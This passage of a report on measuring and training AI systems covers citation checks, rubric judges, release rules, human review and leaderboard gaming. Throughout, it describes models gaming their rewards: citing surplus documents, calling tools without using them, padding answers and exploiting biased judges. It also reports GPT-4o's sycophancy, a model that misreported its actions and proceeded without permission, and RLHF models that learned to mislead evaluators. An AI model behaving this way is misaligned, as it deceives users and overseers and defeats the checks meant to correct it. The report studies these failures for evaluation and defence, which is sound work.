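Miroyan and colleagues automated the check. A language model split each answer into claims paired with links, a program fetched each linked page, and the model labelled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. They collected more than 20,000 web documents for 780 conversations.

In training, checking every citation in one pass over 20,000 questions, with 16 answers to each and six citations per answer, requires 1.9 million checks. A team can instead check two random citations from each answer. For the answer with 24 citations, this has an 87% chance of finding an unsound one. If only one of six citations is unsound, the chance falls to 33%, but a large enough penalty can still discourage unsound citations.

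The team also needs rules for unclear cases. Naboulsi counted a real work with the wrong year or venue as real, but a real title with another work's authors as fabricated. The checker couldn't verify some citations, often because it lacked access to paywalled work or case law. A team can score these once as sound and once as unsound to see whether its conclusions change. When Naboulsi treated them all as fabricated, the main results held.

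The checker itself can change over time. Partway through Naboulsi's project, the share of reviewed citations it labelled fabricated jumped from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of material had hardly changed. Having the checker re-mark the same few hundred citations at intervals would reveal such a shift.

### Penalising surplus citations

A model that searches for documents can game recall by citing everything it retrieves. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, call this "citation hacking" and add a penalty for it when training a search agent. A judge scores whether the cited documents contain the facts needed for the answer (coverage) and whether the agent has cited irrelevant ones (redundancy). The reward combines three standardised scores:

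reward = 2 × outcome + 3 × coverage − 1 × redundancy

Coverage counts three times as much as redundancy, so citing every document still raises the score if the increase in coverage, measured in standard deviations, is more than a third of the increase in redundancy. That penalty for surplus citations seems light. The researchers don't report results with and without it, so its effect is unknown.

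They did test ways to reward the agent for replying that it lacks enough information. A fixed reward of only 0.05 for abstaining, compared with 1 for a correct answer, led an agent trained from scratch to abstain on 99.9% of questions. A reward that depended on each question's difficulty worked better. For an agent that had first learned from examples, this reward raised the share of attempted answers that were correct from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

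### Does the answer depend on the evidence?

A citation can be real and relevant even if the model never used it. The model may have answered from memory and attached a suitable document afterwards. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related behavior, "tool-call hacking", in which an agent earns its reward by calling search tools without relying on what they return.

Their training method makes the agent declare after each search whether the results were helpful and, if so, which documents it is using. A program then tests that declaration by changing the evidence:

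1. If the agent said yes, the program replaces the cited documents with unrelated text. The agent's probability of saying yes should fall.
2. If the agent said no, the program inserts a passage that looks relevant. The probability of saying yes should rise.

The reward is the size of the change in the right direction. An agent whose probability of saying yes falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when the program removes the documents earns 0.7, while one whose probability falls only to 0.85 earns 0.05. To limit computation, the program usually tests one step per answer.

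The method uses two other rewards. One checks that the agent cites only documents it received. The other initially rewards answers that the cited evidence supports, then shifts towards rewarding correct answers as the agent improves.

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with an agent that had the same tools but earned rewards only for format and correct answers. On seven sets of questions, the new agent's accuracy, as judged by a language model, was 4 to 11 percentage points higher. The comparison agent had come to rely on web search, which made up 94.6% of its tool calls, and it rarely opened the pages it found. In one published example, the researchers replaced the search results with the word "content". The comparison agent wrote that it had found the information, while the new agent reported that nothing was relevant and tried another tool.

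These results measure correct answers and tool use, not whether the citations are sound. The evidence swap tests only the agent's judgment of whether the documents helped. An agent could learn to notice that a document is off topic and still write its final answer from memory.

A team can test more directly whether an answer depends on the document it cites. The team can give the model a document with an invented detail, such as the opening hours of a fictional clinic, and ask a question whose answer depends on that detail. It then changes the detail and asks again. If the model gives the same answer and still cites the document, it didn't base the answer on the document. The detail should be something the model can't already know, because a model that rejects a false claim about a familiar drug may be right to ignore the document.

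## Running several measures side by side

Length penalties and citation checks each correct one weakness in a rubric score, but however many corrections a team adds, the score is still one number. A rise in that number looks the same whether the answers are improving or the model has found an easier way to earn points. A team can distinguish these cases by tracking a held-out measure alongside the score, because the two curves diverge when the model is gaming the rubric.

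A measure can have one of three roles:

| Role | What a better result changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | The model itself, or its rank | The rubric score in training |
| Blocking | Nothing above a set limit; below it, the release waits | The share of correct answers |
| Watched | Nothing, and the people tuning the system don't see it | A reference judge's score on separate questions |

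A blocking measure applies to the whole system, unlike a hard requirement in a rubric, which sets the score of a single answer to zero. Moving a blocking or watched measure into the reward makes it much less useful as a check, because the model then learns to raise it too.

### Two judges, every 20 steps

*Rubric Dropout* gives a clear example of two measures diverging. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical questions with about 30 criteria each and, in separate runs, on science questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the medical model on 1,000 HealthBench Hard conversations and the science model on 368 ResearchQA questions, all from outside the training data. The reference judge cost at least 20 times as much per token, so it was affordable only for periodic checks.

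In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter model's two scores rose together until about step 240, when the reference score peaked at 31.2%. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%, while the reference score fell to an average of 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 points to as much as 44. In science, the reference score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and then fell to 46%.

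The training judge's mistakes nearly all favoured the model. At step 600 of the medical run, it credited 87.7% of the positive criteria, while the reference judge credited 48.7%. It withheld credit that the reference judge would have given on only 2.5%. The late science answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit. Logging answer lengths would have given a useful warning there with almost no effort.

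### Why a fixed bias can't bend the curve

The reference judge isn't perfect either, and it may be too strict. But suppose its strictness stays the same throughout training:

reference score at step t = true quality at step t + b

Here b is the judge's bias. Subtracting the score at one step from the score at another removes b, so the bias can't affect the direction of the curve. A judge that scores everything 10 points too low would show a fall from 31 to 28 when quality had fallen from 41 to 38. The same applies to a training judge that always scores 10 points too high. The original 29-point gap is therefore hard to interpret, but fixed biases can't explain why it widened or why one score fell as the other rose.

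A bias that affects some answers more than others could explain it. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 is particularly biased against long, templated answers, the scores it gives would fall as the model adopted them, even if the medical content stayed just as good. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but argue against it, citing the templates themselves and which criteria the training judge wrongly credited. However, no people marked the answers. A team that sees the same pattern could ask experts to mark a few dozen answers from before and after the peak, without telling them which are which.

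### Rewarding a changing set of criteria

The researchers address this by leaving out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The judge scores all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A stock layout that satisfies "well organised" then earns points only on the steps that include that criterion, so training reinforces that layout less often. The method adds no judge calls.

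| Criteria left out | Medicine: peak | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 | Science: fall from peak by step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 | 21.5 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 | 18.0 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 | 16.4 |

These are the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. Dropping half the criteria raised the late science score by 7 points and the late medical score by 2. This slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the peaks hardly changed. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given 67.5%, compared with the 57.4% that the model averaged late in training with dropout. Acting on the reference judge's scores would therefore have helped more than dropout did. The highest of 30 checks will slightly overstate the model's performance, so the team should confirm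 the chosen version on fresh questions.

Random dropping works less well when several criteria cover the same thing. One medical rubric has a criterion for explaining how loose ligaments relate to a child's elbow injury and another for using the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Dropping each independently with a 50% chance removes both only 25% of the time, while dropping them as a block removes both 50% of the time. With r duplicates and a dropout rate of f, the chance of removing all of them is fʳ if they are dropped independently and f if they are dropped as a block.

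Dropping related criteria together, in blocks, improved the late reference score in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, is doubtful. This was the only case in which the researchers ran each version twice. The later runs scored 25.9 with blocks and 23.1 with ordinary dropout, but the earlier runs reversed the order, at 25.1 and 26.2. The model trained without dropout scored 23.2, so ordinary dropout helped by 3 points in one run and not at all in the other. The 7-point gain in science is larger than that variation, but most of the other gains are not.

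### Merging the measures into one reward

If one measure can be gamed, a team might put several into the reward and hope that the model has to satisfy them all. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) show how this can fail even when every measure is valid. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, worth up to 1 point each, for a correct final answer, the required format and an acceptable length.

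Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the share of correct answers fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. A short, tidy, wrong answer earns 2 of the 3 points, while a correct answer that runs out of space before closing the required tags may earn only 1. The same arithmetic let answer B tie with answer A, and grouping criteria addresses this problem within a rubric.

The model then has trouble recovering, because a group of eight answers gives it no information about how to get the answer right if all eight are wrong. If every problem were equally hard, the share of these all-wrong groups would rise from 9% to 47% as accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%.

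Yuan and colleagues' final results show how well a merged score can hide this:

| Model and task | Merged score before | Merged score after | Correctness before | Correctness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 46.0 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 37.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cited answers to ELI5 questions | 30.3 | 43.3 | 21.7 | 14.8 |

In the second row, which uses everyday questions that need long explanations, citation quality rose from 38.9 to 71.7, which more than made up for the drop in correctness.

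Their remedy adjusts the weights during training. A measure gets more weight when it lags behind the others, fluctuates or stops improving, and less once it is high and stable. This raised Qwen's accuracy in mathematics to 60.7. The model's merged score was only 66.8, so choosing by that score would have meant picking the model that was worse at mathematics. Giving accuracy half of the total weight from the start gave an accuracy of only 45.9.

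Merging doesn't always do this much damage. With PPO, another training algorithm, equal weights left Qwen's accuracy at 54.3, close to where it started. The adaptive weights also can't fix a faulty measure. They raised Llama's correctness on ELI5 from 21.7 to 65.3, but Qwen's only from 22.2 to 23.5. An automated evaluator produced these scores, and Llama's threefold rise is a good reason to check whether the model is gaming the evaluator.

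### Averaging several judges

A team can also combine several judges that score the same quality, so that one judge's mistake doesn't decide the reward. Before rubrics became common, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tried this with ensembles of five reward models. In some ensembles, the members shared a pretrained model and differed only in their final training. In others, they also came from separately pretrained models.

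In one test, reward models picked the best summary of a Reddit post from a set of candidates, and a larger reward model compared the pick with the original model's usual output. The picks won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

In reinforcement learning, gaming continued wherever the ensemble's members shared a preference. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the human preference data, but roughly 50% of the answers from the model trained with an ensemble as the reward. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could contradict the source.

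Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, later proved why averaging has this limit. As independent judges join the average, the trained model's quality approaches what training on their common view would produce. If that common view is biased, so is the result. A simple formula for the typical error of the average illustrates this:

typical error = √(b² + σ²/n)

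Here n is the number of judges, b the bias they share and σ the spread of their separate errors. With b = 3 points and σ = 6, one judge is typically off by 6.7 points, the average of four by 4.2 and the average of 25 by 3.2. Adding judges never brings the error below 3, and a model in training can still exploit the shared bias. Adding judges from different developers therefore helps more than adding copies of one judge, though different developers may still train on much the same data.

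### What an accuracy score leaves out

A single number can also mislead when nobody has trained on it. AA-Omniscience, a test by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions without access to search and tells the model to answer only if it is confident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define two measures:

accuracy = correct answers / all questions

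guessing rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

They call the second one the "hallucination rate". Partly correct answers and refusals to answer count in its denominator but not as wrong.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but it guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. If two models with these guessing rates each answered 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, both would have 70% accuracy, but one would give 177 wrong answers and the other 12. For a user who can't check the answers, that difference may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

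Scoring models on accuracy alone rewards guessing, because a refusal never counts as correct. But a model can guess less often and still know as much. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

The guessing rate is just as misleading by itself. A model that refuses every question has a rate of zero. The third-lowest rate on the current list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and divides by the number of questions. In 2025, a model that refused everything would have scored zero on this measure and ranked fourth out of 36, because only three models had more right answers than wrong ones.

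The company's Intelligence Index combines these results with many others. In version 5.0, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and not guessing for 5%, according to a breakdown by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. Cutting the guessing rate from 59% to 4% would therefore add 2.75 points to the index, and a model could gain about as much by improving 18 points on a coding test that counts for 15%. That weighting may be reasonable for a general ranking, but a hospital choosing a model should look at accuracy and the guessing rate separately.

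### A rule for holding a release

A team should write down its release rule before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to explain away the inconvenient ones. For a research assistant, the rule might be:

- The rubric score, which is the headline number, must rise by at least 2 points.
- The share of correct answers on 1,000 questions may fall by at most 3 points, and citation support (F1) by at most 0.03. If either falls further, the release waits, whatever the headline score.
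- If the average answer exceeds 3,000 characters, someone reads a sample before release.

The table applies this rule to two invented builds.

| Measure | Current system | Build 1 | Build 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | 62 | 68 | 65 |
| Correct answers | 81% | 76% | 82% |
| Average length (characters) | 2,400 | 3,900 | 2,700 |
| Citation support (F1) | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Decision | – | Hold | Release |

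Build 1 has the best headline score, and a team that looked at nothing else would release it. At the HealthBench Professional rate, its 1,500 extra characters would account for about 4.4 of the 6 points it gained. Together with the falls in correctness and citation support, this suggests the build adds unsupported claims. Length doesn't block a release by itself, since a longer answer may be better, but it helps reviewers decide where to look. The same rule would have held back both models in Yuan and colleagues' results, where correctness fell by 18 and 7 points.

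Artificial Analysis applies a similar principle to individual documents in its version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey. A document that meets every rubric criterion receives no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

### The price of more checks

Every blocking measure will sometimes stop a sound release. If ten independent measures each do so 5% of the time, at least one of them will stop about 40% of sound releases (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

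The margins determine that 5%. If two equally good systems each answer 1,000 questions and get about 81% right, the measured difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.75 points. The new system will appear at least 2.9 points worse 5% of the time by chance, which is why the rule sets a 3-point limit. This calculation treats the two systems' results as independent. If both answer the same questions, the difference usually varies less and the margin can be narrower.

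Wider margins reduce false alarms but miss more real declines. The table compares three policies for ten independent checks. Its last column shows how often the correctness check would catch a real fall from 81% to 76%.

| Policy | Sound releases held | Real 5-point fall caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms per check | 40% | 88% |
| 0.5% false alarms per check | 5% | 60% |
| 5% per check, but a failed check must fail again on fresh questions | 2.5% | 77% |

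Retesting is the best compromise here, though it requires more questions. It also favours passing, like New York's former rule of marking narrowly failing exams a second time. But unlike in New York, the team has worked out the effect in advance and allows only one retest.

If each check wrongly holds 5% of sound releases, three independent checks would hold 14% and ten would hold 40%. Real checks are rarely independent. An invented claim with an invented source, for example, lowers both correctness and citation support. False alarms will therefore tend to coincide, and ten checks will probably hold fewer than 40% of sound releases. Even so, most teams should let only two or three measures block a release and monitor the rest.

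### When every measure misses the same fault

Publishing a blocking measure makes it a target too. A team whose build narrowly fails on citation support has a reason to work on that number instead of on the answers. The pressure is weaker than in training because a build gains nothing by exceeding the limit. Conflicting measures also help, since padding an answer to cover more criteria makes it longer, and adding doubtful references lowers citation precision. But a patient team can still learn to satisfy any fixed set of measures, so at least one should stay hidden.

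A hidden copy of a public test is the easiest second measure to interpret. When Artificial Analysis introduced the current version of AA-Omniscience in October 2026, it compared 86 models' net scores on public and private questions. The scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores averaged 0.2 points lower. Widespread training on the public questions would have raised the public scores, so this is good evidence against leaked questions, though not against other kinds of gaming.

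Gaming is harder to detect when the measures share a blind spot. Both the reference judge and GPT-4.1 wrongly gave good scores to the needless refusals that Liu and colleagues found, so a team tracking those two judges would have seen both scores rise together. Scores that rise together therefore don't rule out gaming, though diverging scores are evidence of it.

A third language model might well have missed the refusals too, but a program that counted them would probably have caught the problem within a few checks. Measures that work in different ways are less likely to share a fault, so a team gets more from combining a judge with an exam that has fixed answers, a program that opens the cited pages, and the self-internalization gap. Each of these covers only a small part of what makes an answer good. The team still needs people to read the advice and decide whether someone could safely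 act on it.

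## Adding human review

Unlike automated measures, people who read a system's answers can notice faults that no criterion names and check whether the judge and the other measures still work. Liu and colleagues found their model's needless refusals by reading its answers. Once reviewers have described such a fault, the team can usually write a criterion for it or a program that counts it.

Before reviewers start, the team has to decide what they will see and how much their opinion will count.

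| Option | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison without the rubric | Finding faults that no criterion covers | Reviewers apply their own standards |
| Scoring with the rubric | Finding the judge's false credits | Has the same blind spots as the rubric |
| Experts | Finding errors that users can't see | Cost |
| Users | Learning whether an answer met a real need | Users may reward flattery or a long list of citations |
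| Random answers | Estimating how common a fault is | Misses rare faults |
| Highest-scoring answers | Seeing what the score has begun to reward | Can't give an overall fault rate |
| Advice | Avoids needless delays | Managers can ignore it |
| Veto | Managers can't ignore it | Stops some sound releases |

In a blind comparison, a reviewer sees two answers to the same question in random order, without knowing which system wrote which, and says which is better and why. The reasons are often more useful than the votes. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test in which professionals from 44 occupations compared models' work with that of human experts. The reviewers' comments showed that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed instructions. A new prompt that told GPT-5 to check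 its layouts, among other things, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points and eliminated black squares that had appeared in more than half of the model's PDFs.

Blinding is never perfect. Grok sometimes referred to itself by name, and OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes.

Human reviewers who only fill in the rubric may confirm an improvement and miss a decline, as the model judges using the rubric did in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues.

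### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

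The first account attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. According to the second, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before its release, the update generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. None of the tests in the release process tracked sycophancy. The update also did well in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. The A/B tests weren't an independent check, because thumbs-up ratings counted both in their results and in the training reward.

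OpenAI's own experts also talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between those impressions and the good numbers, and it released the update because the users who had tried it liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

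OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times investigation, disputes the first claim. Of the more than 40 current and former employees interviewed, three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss this version's sycophancy. If so, the reviewers had identified the fault, and the company gave more weight to the numbers.

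The same investigation found that the A/B testers had been more likely to return to ChatGPT every day, a metric the product team had come to consider important. The rollback also restored a March version that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had counted among the overly sycophantic ones. OpenAI didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

### Did the changes to the release process last?

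OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative or A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to spot checks, let volunteers try some models early, and publish the known limitations of small updates.

OpenAI added the sycophancy tests within months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. Because that score was also a reward, the results from real conversations are more informative. In early trials, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. Silberling's *OpenAI removes access to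 sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it in February 2026.

OpenAI also consulted more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update that reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5 before its release. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI piloted a cheaper check. It took recent conversations with an earlier model, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and labelled the results automatically. Other teams could copy this to get realistic material for reviewers.

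The best evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch is from September 2026, when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) explains that the model had become worse in two areas, deception and seeking authorisation. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

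A harder test of the promise would be a model that scores very well but that experts simply dislike, as happened in April 2025. The commercial pressure also remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### How much do experts agree?

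The professionals who compared work for GDPval spent over an hour on each comparison on average, yet they often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement as

agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

Here H₁ and H₂ are two reviewers' verdicts on the same piece of work, with 1 for preferring the model's version, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and an expert and the automated judge agreed 65.7% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. The judge, which was based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, so its average agreement overstates how useful it would be to OpenAI.

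If one version is always truly better and reviewers make independent mistakes, 71% agreement between two reviewers means that each picks the better version about 82% of the time. A majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. These assumptions are generous, but the calculation shows why a team should get several opinions on an important comparison.

Physicians disagree too, even about single criteria. HealthBench's developers had physicians check whether answers met 34 widely applicable criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of the verdicts were "met", two physicians who guessed at that rate would disagree only 35% of the time. Almost every case had just two physicians, so Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.36. The original HealthBench paper found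 that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, and both figures were between 55% and 75%.

Replacing the reviewers would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Missing context mattered more, with the odds of disagreement 2.55 times as high when a conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. But these problems with context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer cases would help only a little.

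*ClinConsensus* (2026) compares two groups of physicians who marked the same 5,750 Chinese-language answers. Their agreement was substantial but uneven. The disagreements often seemed to involve answers that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. Model judges also have difficulty with implied claims.

Narrow questions also produce more consistent results than broad ones. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), two actors each played the patient in ten simulated consultations, so the researchers could compare how the same doctors and AI systems ranked each time. Rankings by total rubric score matched closely, with a correlation of 0.915 out of a maximum of 1, but ratings of how clearly the doctor explained things had poor reliability. Reviewers can still agree perfectly on a list that omits the main problem,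 so a rubric isn't the better tool for every purpose. A team that wants open-ended opinions should expect more disagreement and recruit more reviewers.

When human reviewers and a model judge disagree about facts, the humans may be wrong. In tests of GPT-5, OpenAI found that human checkers agreed with a model judge that had web access on 75% of factual claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. Instead of checking facts, reviewers should probably focus on whether an answer makes sense for the person who asked.

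### When reviewers are misled

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is the best-known evidence against relying on people alone. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with rewards that imitated human approval. Some models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, and others wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program. They could consult the story and run the code, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

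| Task | Rise in approval after training (points) | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward specific to the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The trained models supported wrong answers with invented quotations and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the evaluators' simple tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), so lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

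A later re-examination by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll weakened this evidence considerably. Their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reports that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the story. The models therefore had no way to learn which answers were right and could raise their reward only by sounding convincing. The researchers reran one of the three experiments with full stories, a newer model and other fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the gaming disappeared. They didn't repeat the human evaluations.

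Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the same post. They argue that many companies also cut long texts in training, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. This fairly describes some human review, but it means the study shows only what can happen when the reward can't depend on the truth, not what ordinary training does.

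Even before the training, evaluators given three minutes reached the wrong verdict on 41% to 43% of story questions, when guessing would have produced a 50% error rate. Reviewers this inaccurate would be little use as a check on any model. Reviewers need the source material, enough time to use it and, for factual questions, a tool for looking things up.

### How many answers to read

Suppose reviewers read 60 random answers and find no serious fault. As with a judge's false credits, that puts the true rate below about 5% at 95% confidence, because a 5% rate would produce such a clean sample less than 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6%). For a sample of n answers, the upper limit p satisfies

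(1 − c × p)ⁿ = 0.05

where c is the share of faults that reviewers catch.

| Share of faults caught | Limit after 60 clean answers | Limit after 300 clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| 35% | 13.9% | 2.8% |

The last row uses roughly the rate at which evaluators caught the trained model's wrong answers in the first experiment by Wen and colleagues. If reviewers caught faults at that rate, finding none in 60 answers would be compatible with a fault in one answer out of seven.

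Random samples also tend to miss rare harms. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculate is 560,000 people. A team would have to sample about 4,300 users at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For harms this rare, the team has to search for relevant conversations or write test cases.

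Blind comparisons have sampling error as well. If two systems are equally good and there are no ties, the standard error of the win rate after 200 comparisons is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

A new system that wins 110 of 200 comparisons (55%) might therefore be no better than the old one. A team needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. That is more than four months of full-time work for one person at GDPval's pace of over an hour per comparison. The 200 comparisons should also use 200 different questions, because several comparisons on one question tend to give similar results.

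Reviewers should read some answers from the top of the score range, where errors do the most damage because further training teaches the model to write more answers like those. Suppose a trick has put 100 faulty answers among the 200 highest-scoring of 10,000, and the other 9,900 have no faults. Only 1% of all the answers are faulty, so a random sample of 60 has a 45% chance of containing at least one. A random sample of 30 from the top 200 would contain about 15.

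The two samples need separate reports. A 50% fault rate among top-scoring outputs is a poor estimate of how often users see the fault, but if it is well above the rate in the random sample, the score is probably rewarding the fault.

### Keeping reviewers useful

Reviewers who mark with a rubric for months may start to look for its criteria even when asked for their own opinion. To detect this, a team can keep some reviewers who never see the rubric. If the experienced reviewers' choices follow the rubric score much more closely than the other group's do, the experienced reviewers are probably still applying the rubric and should go back to checking the judge.

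Tired reviewers are harder to spot, because they can keep returning verdicts at the usual speed. The team can mix in answers with known faults and track how many the reviewers catch early and late in each session. A fall from 18 of 20 to 12 of 20 would be a good reason to shorten the sessions, though it wouldn't prove that reviewers were tired. The same figures give the value of c for the sampling formula.

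The GPT-4o reviewers noticed the problem, but the company decided that good metrics mattered more. A veto would have prevented that, but giving every reviewer a veto would also stop many sound releases. Suppose there are five reviewers, each of whom wrongly objects to 5% of sound releases and notices a real problem half the time.

| Rule | Sound releases stopped | Real problems caught |
|---|---|---|
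| Any one objection stops the release | 23% | 97% |
| Two objections stop the release | 2% | 81% |

These figures assume that reviewers decide independently, so reviewers should write down their verdicts before discussing them. Requiring two objections is the better rule for most products, but a single objection may be enough where a mistake could kill someone.

An objection can pause the release for a few days while someone measures the suspected fault. With the GPT-4o update, the team could have asked fresh reviewers to compare 200 pairs of old and new answers for flattery. If the test confirms the fault and a manager still wants to release, they should have to sign a written explanation, so that the team can later check how often the objectors were right.

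## When teams tune to a known test

A company can raise its score on a test without training a model on the questions. It can enter twenty versions of a model and publish only the best result, or adapt the prompts and tools around the model to one benchmark. It can also leave weak results out of its launch post, or assign engineers to whichever part of an index earns the most points. Most of this looks like ordinary product work to the people doing it, so a shared test needs rules that don't depend on good intentions.

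### Entering many versions

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by public votes between anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few large companies had privately tested many unreleased versions of their models and published only the scores they wanted. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in one month before it released Llama 4.

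Publishing the best of several equally good versions inflates the score, just as resubmitting an unchanged system does. With 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, an Arena score would have a standard error of roughly 10 points. The best of 20 equally good versions would then look about 19 points better than it is.

| Versions tested | Average inflation of the best score (points) |
|---|---|
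| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 18.7 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

The Arena's scale converts a lead of d points into a chance of winning a vote:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

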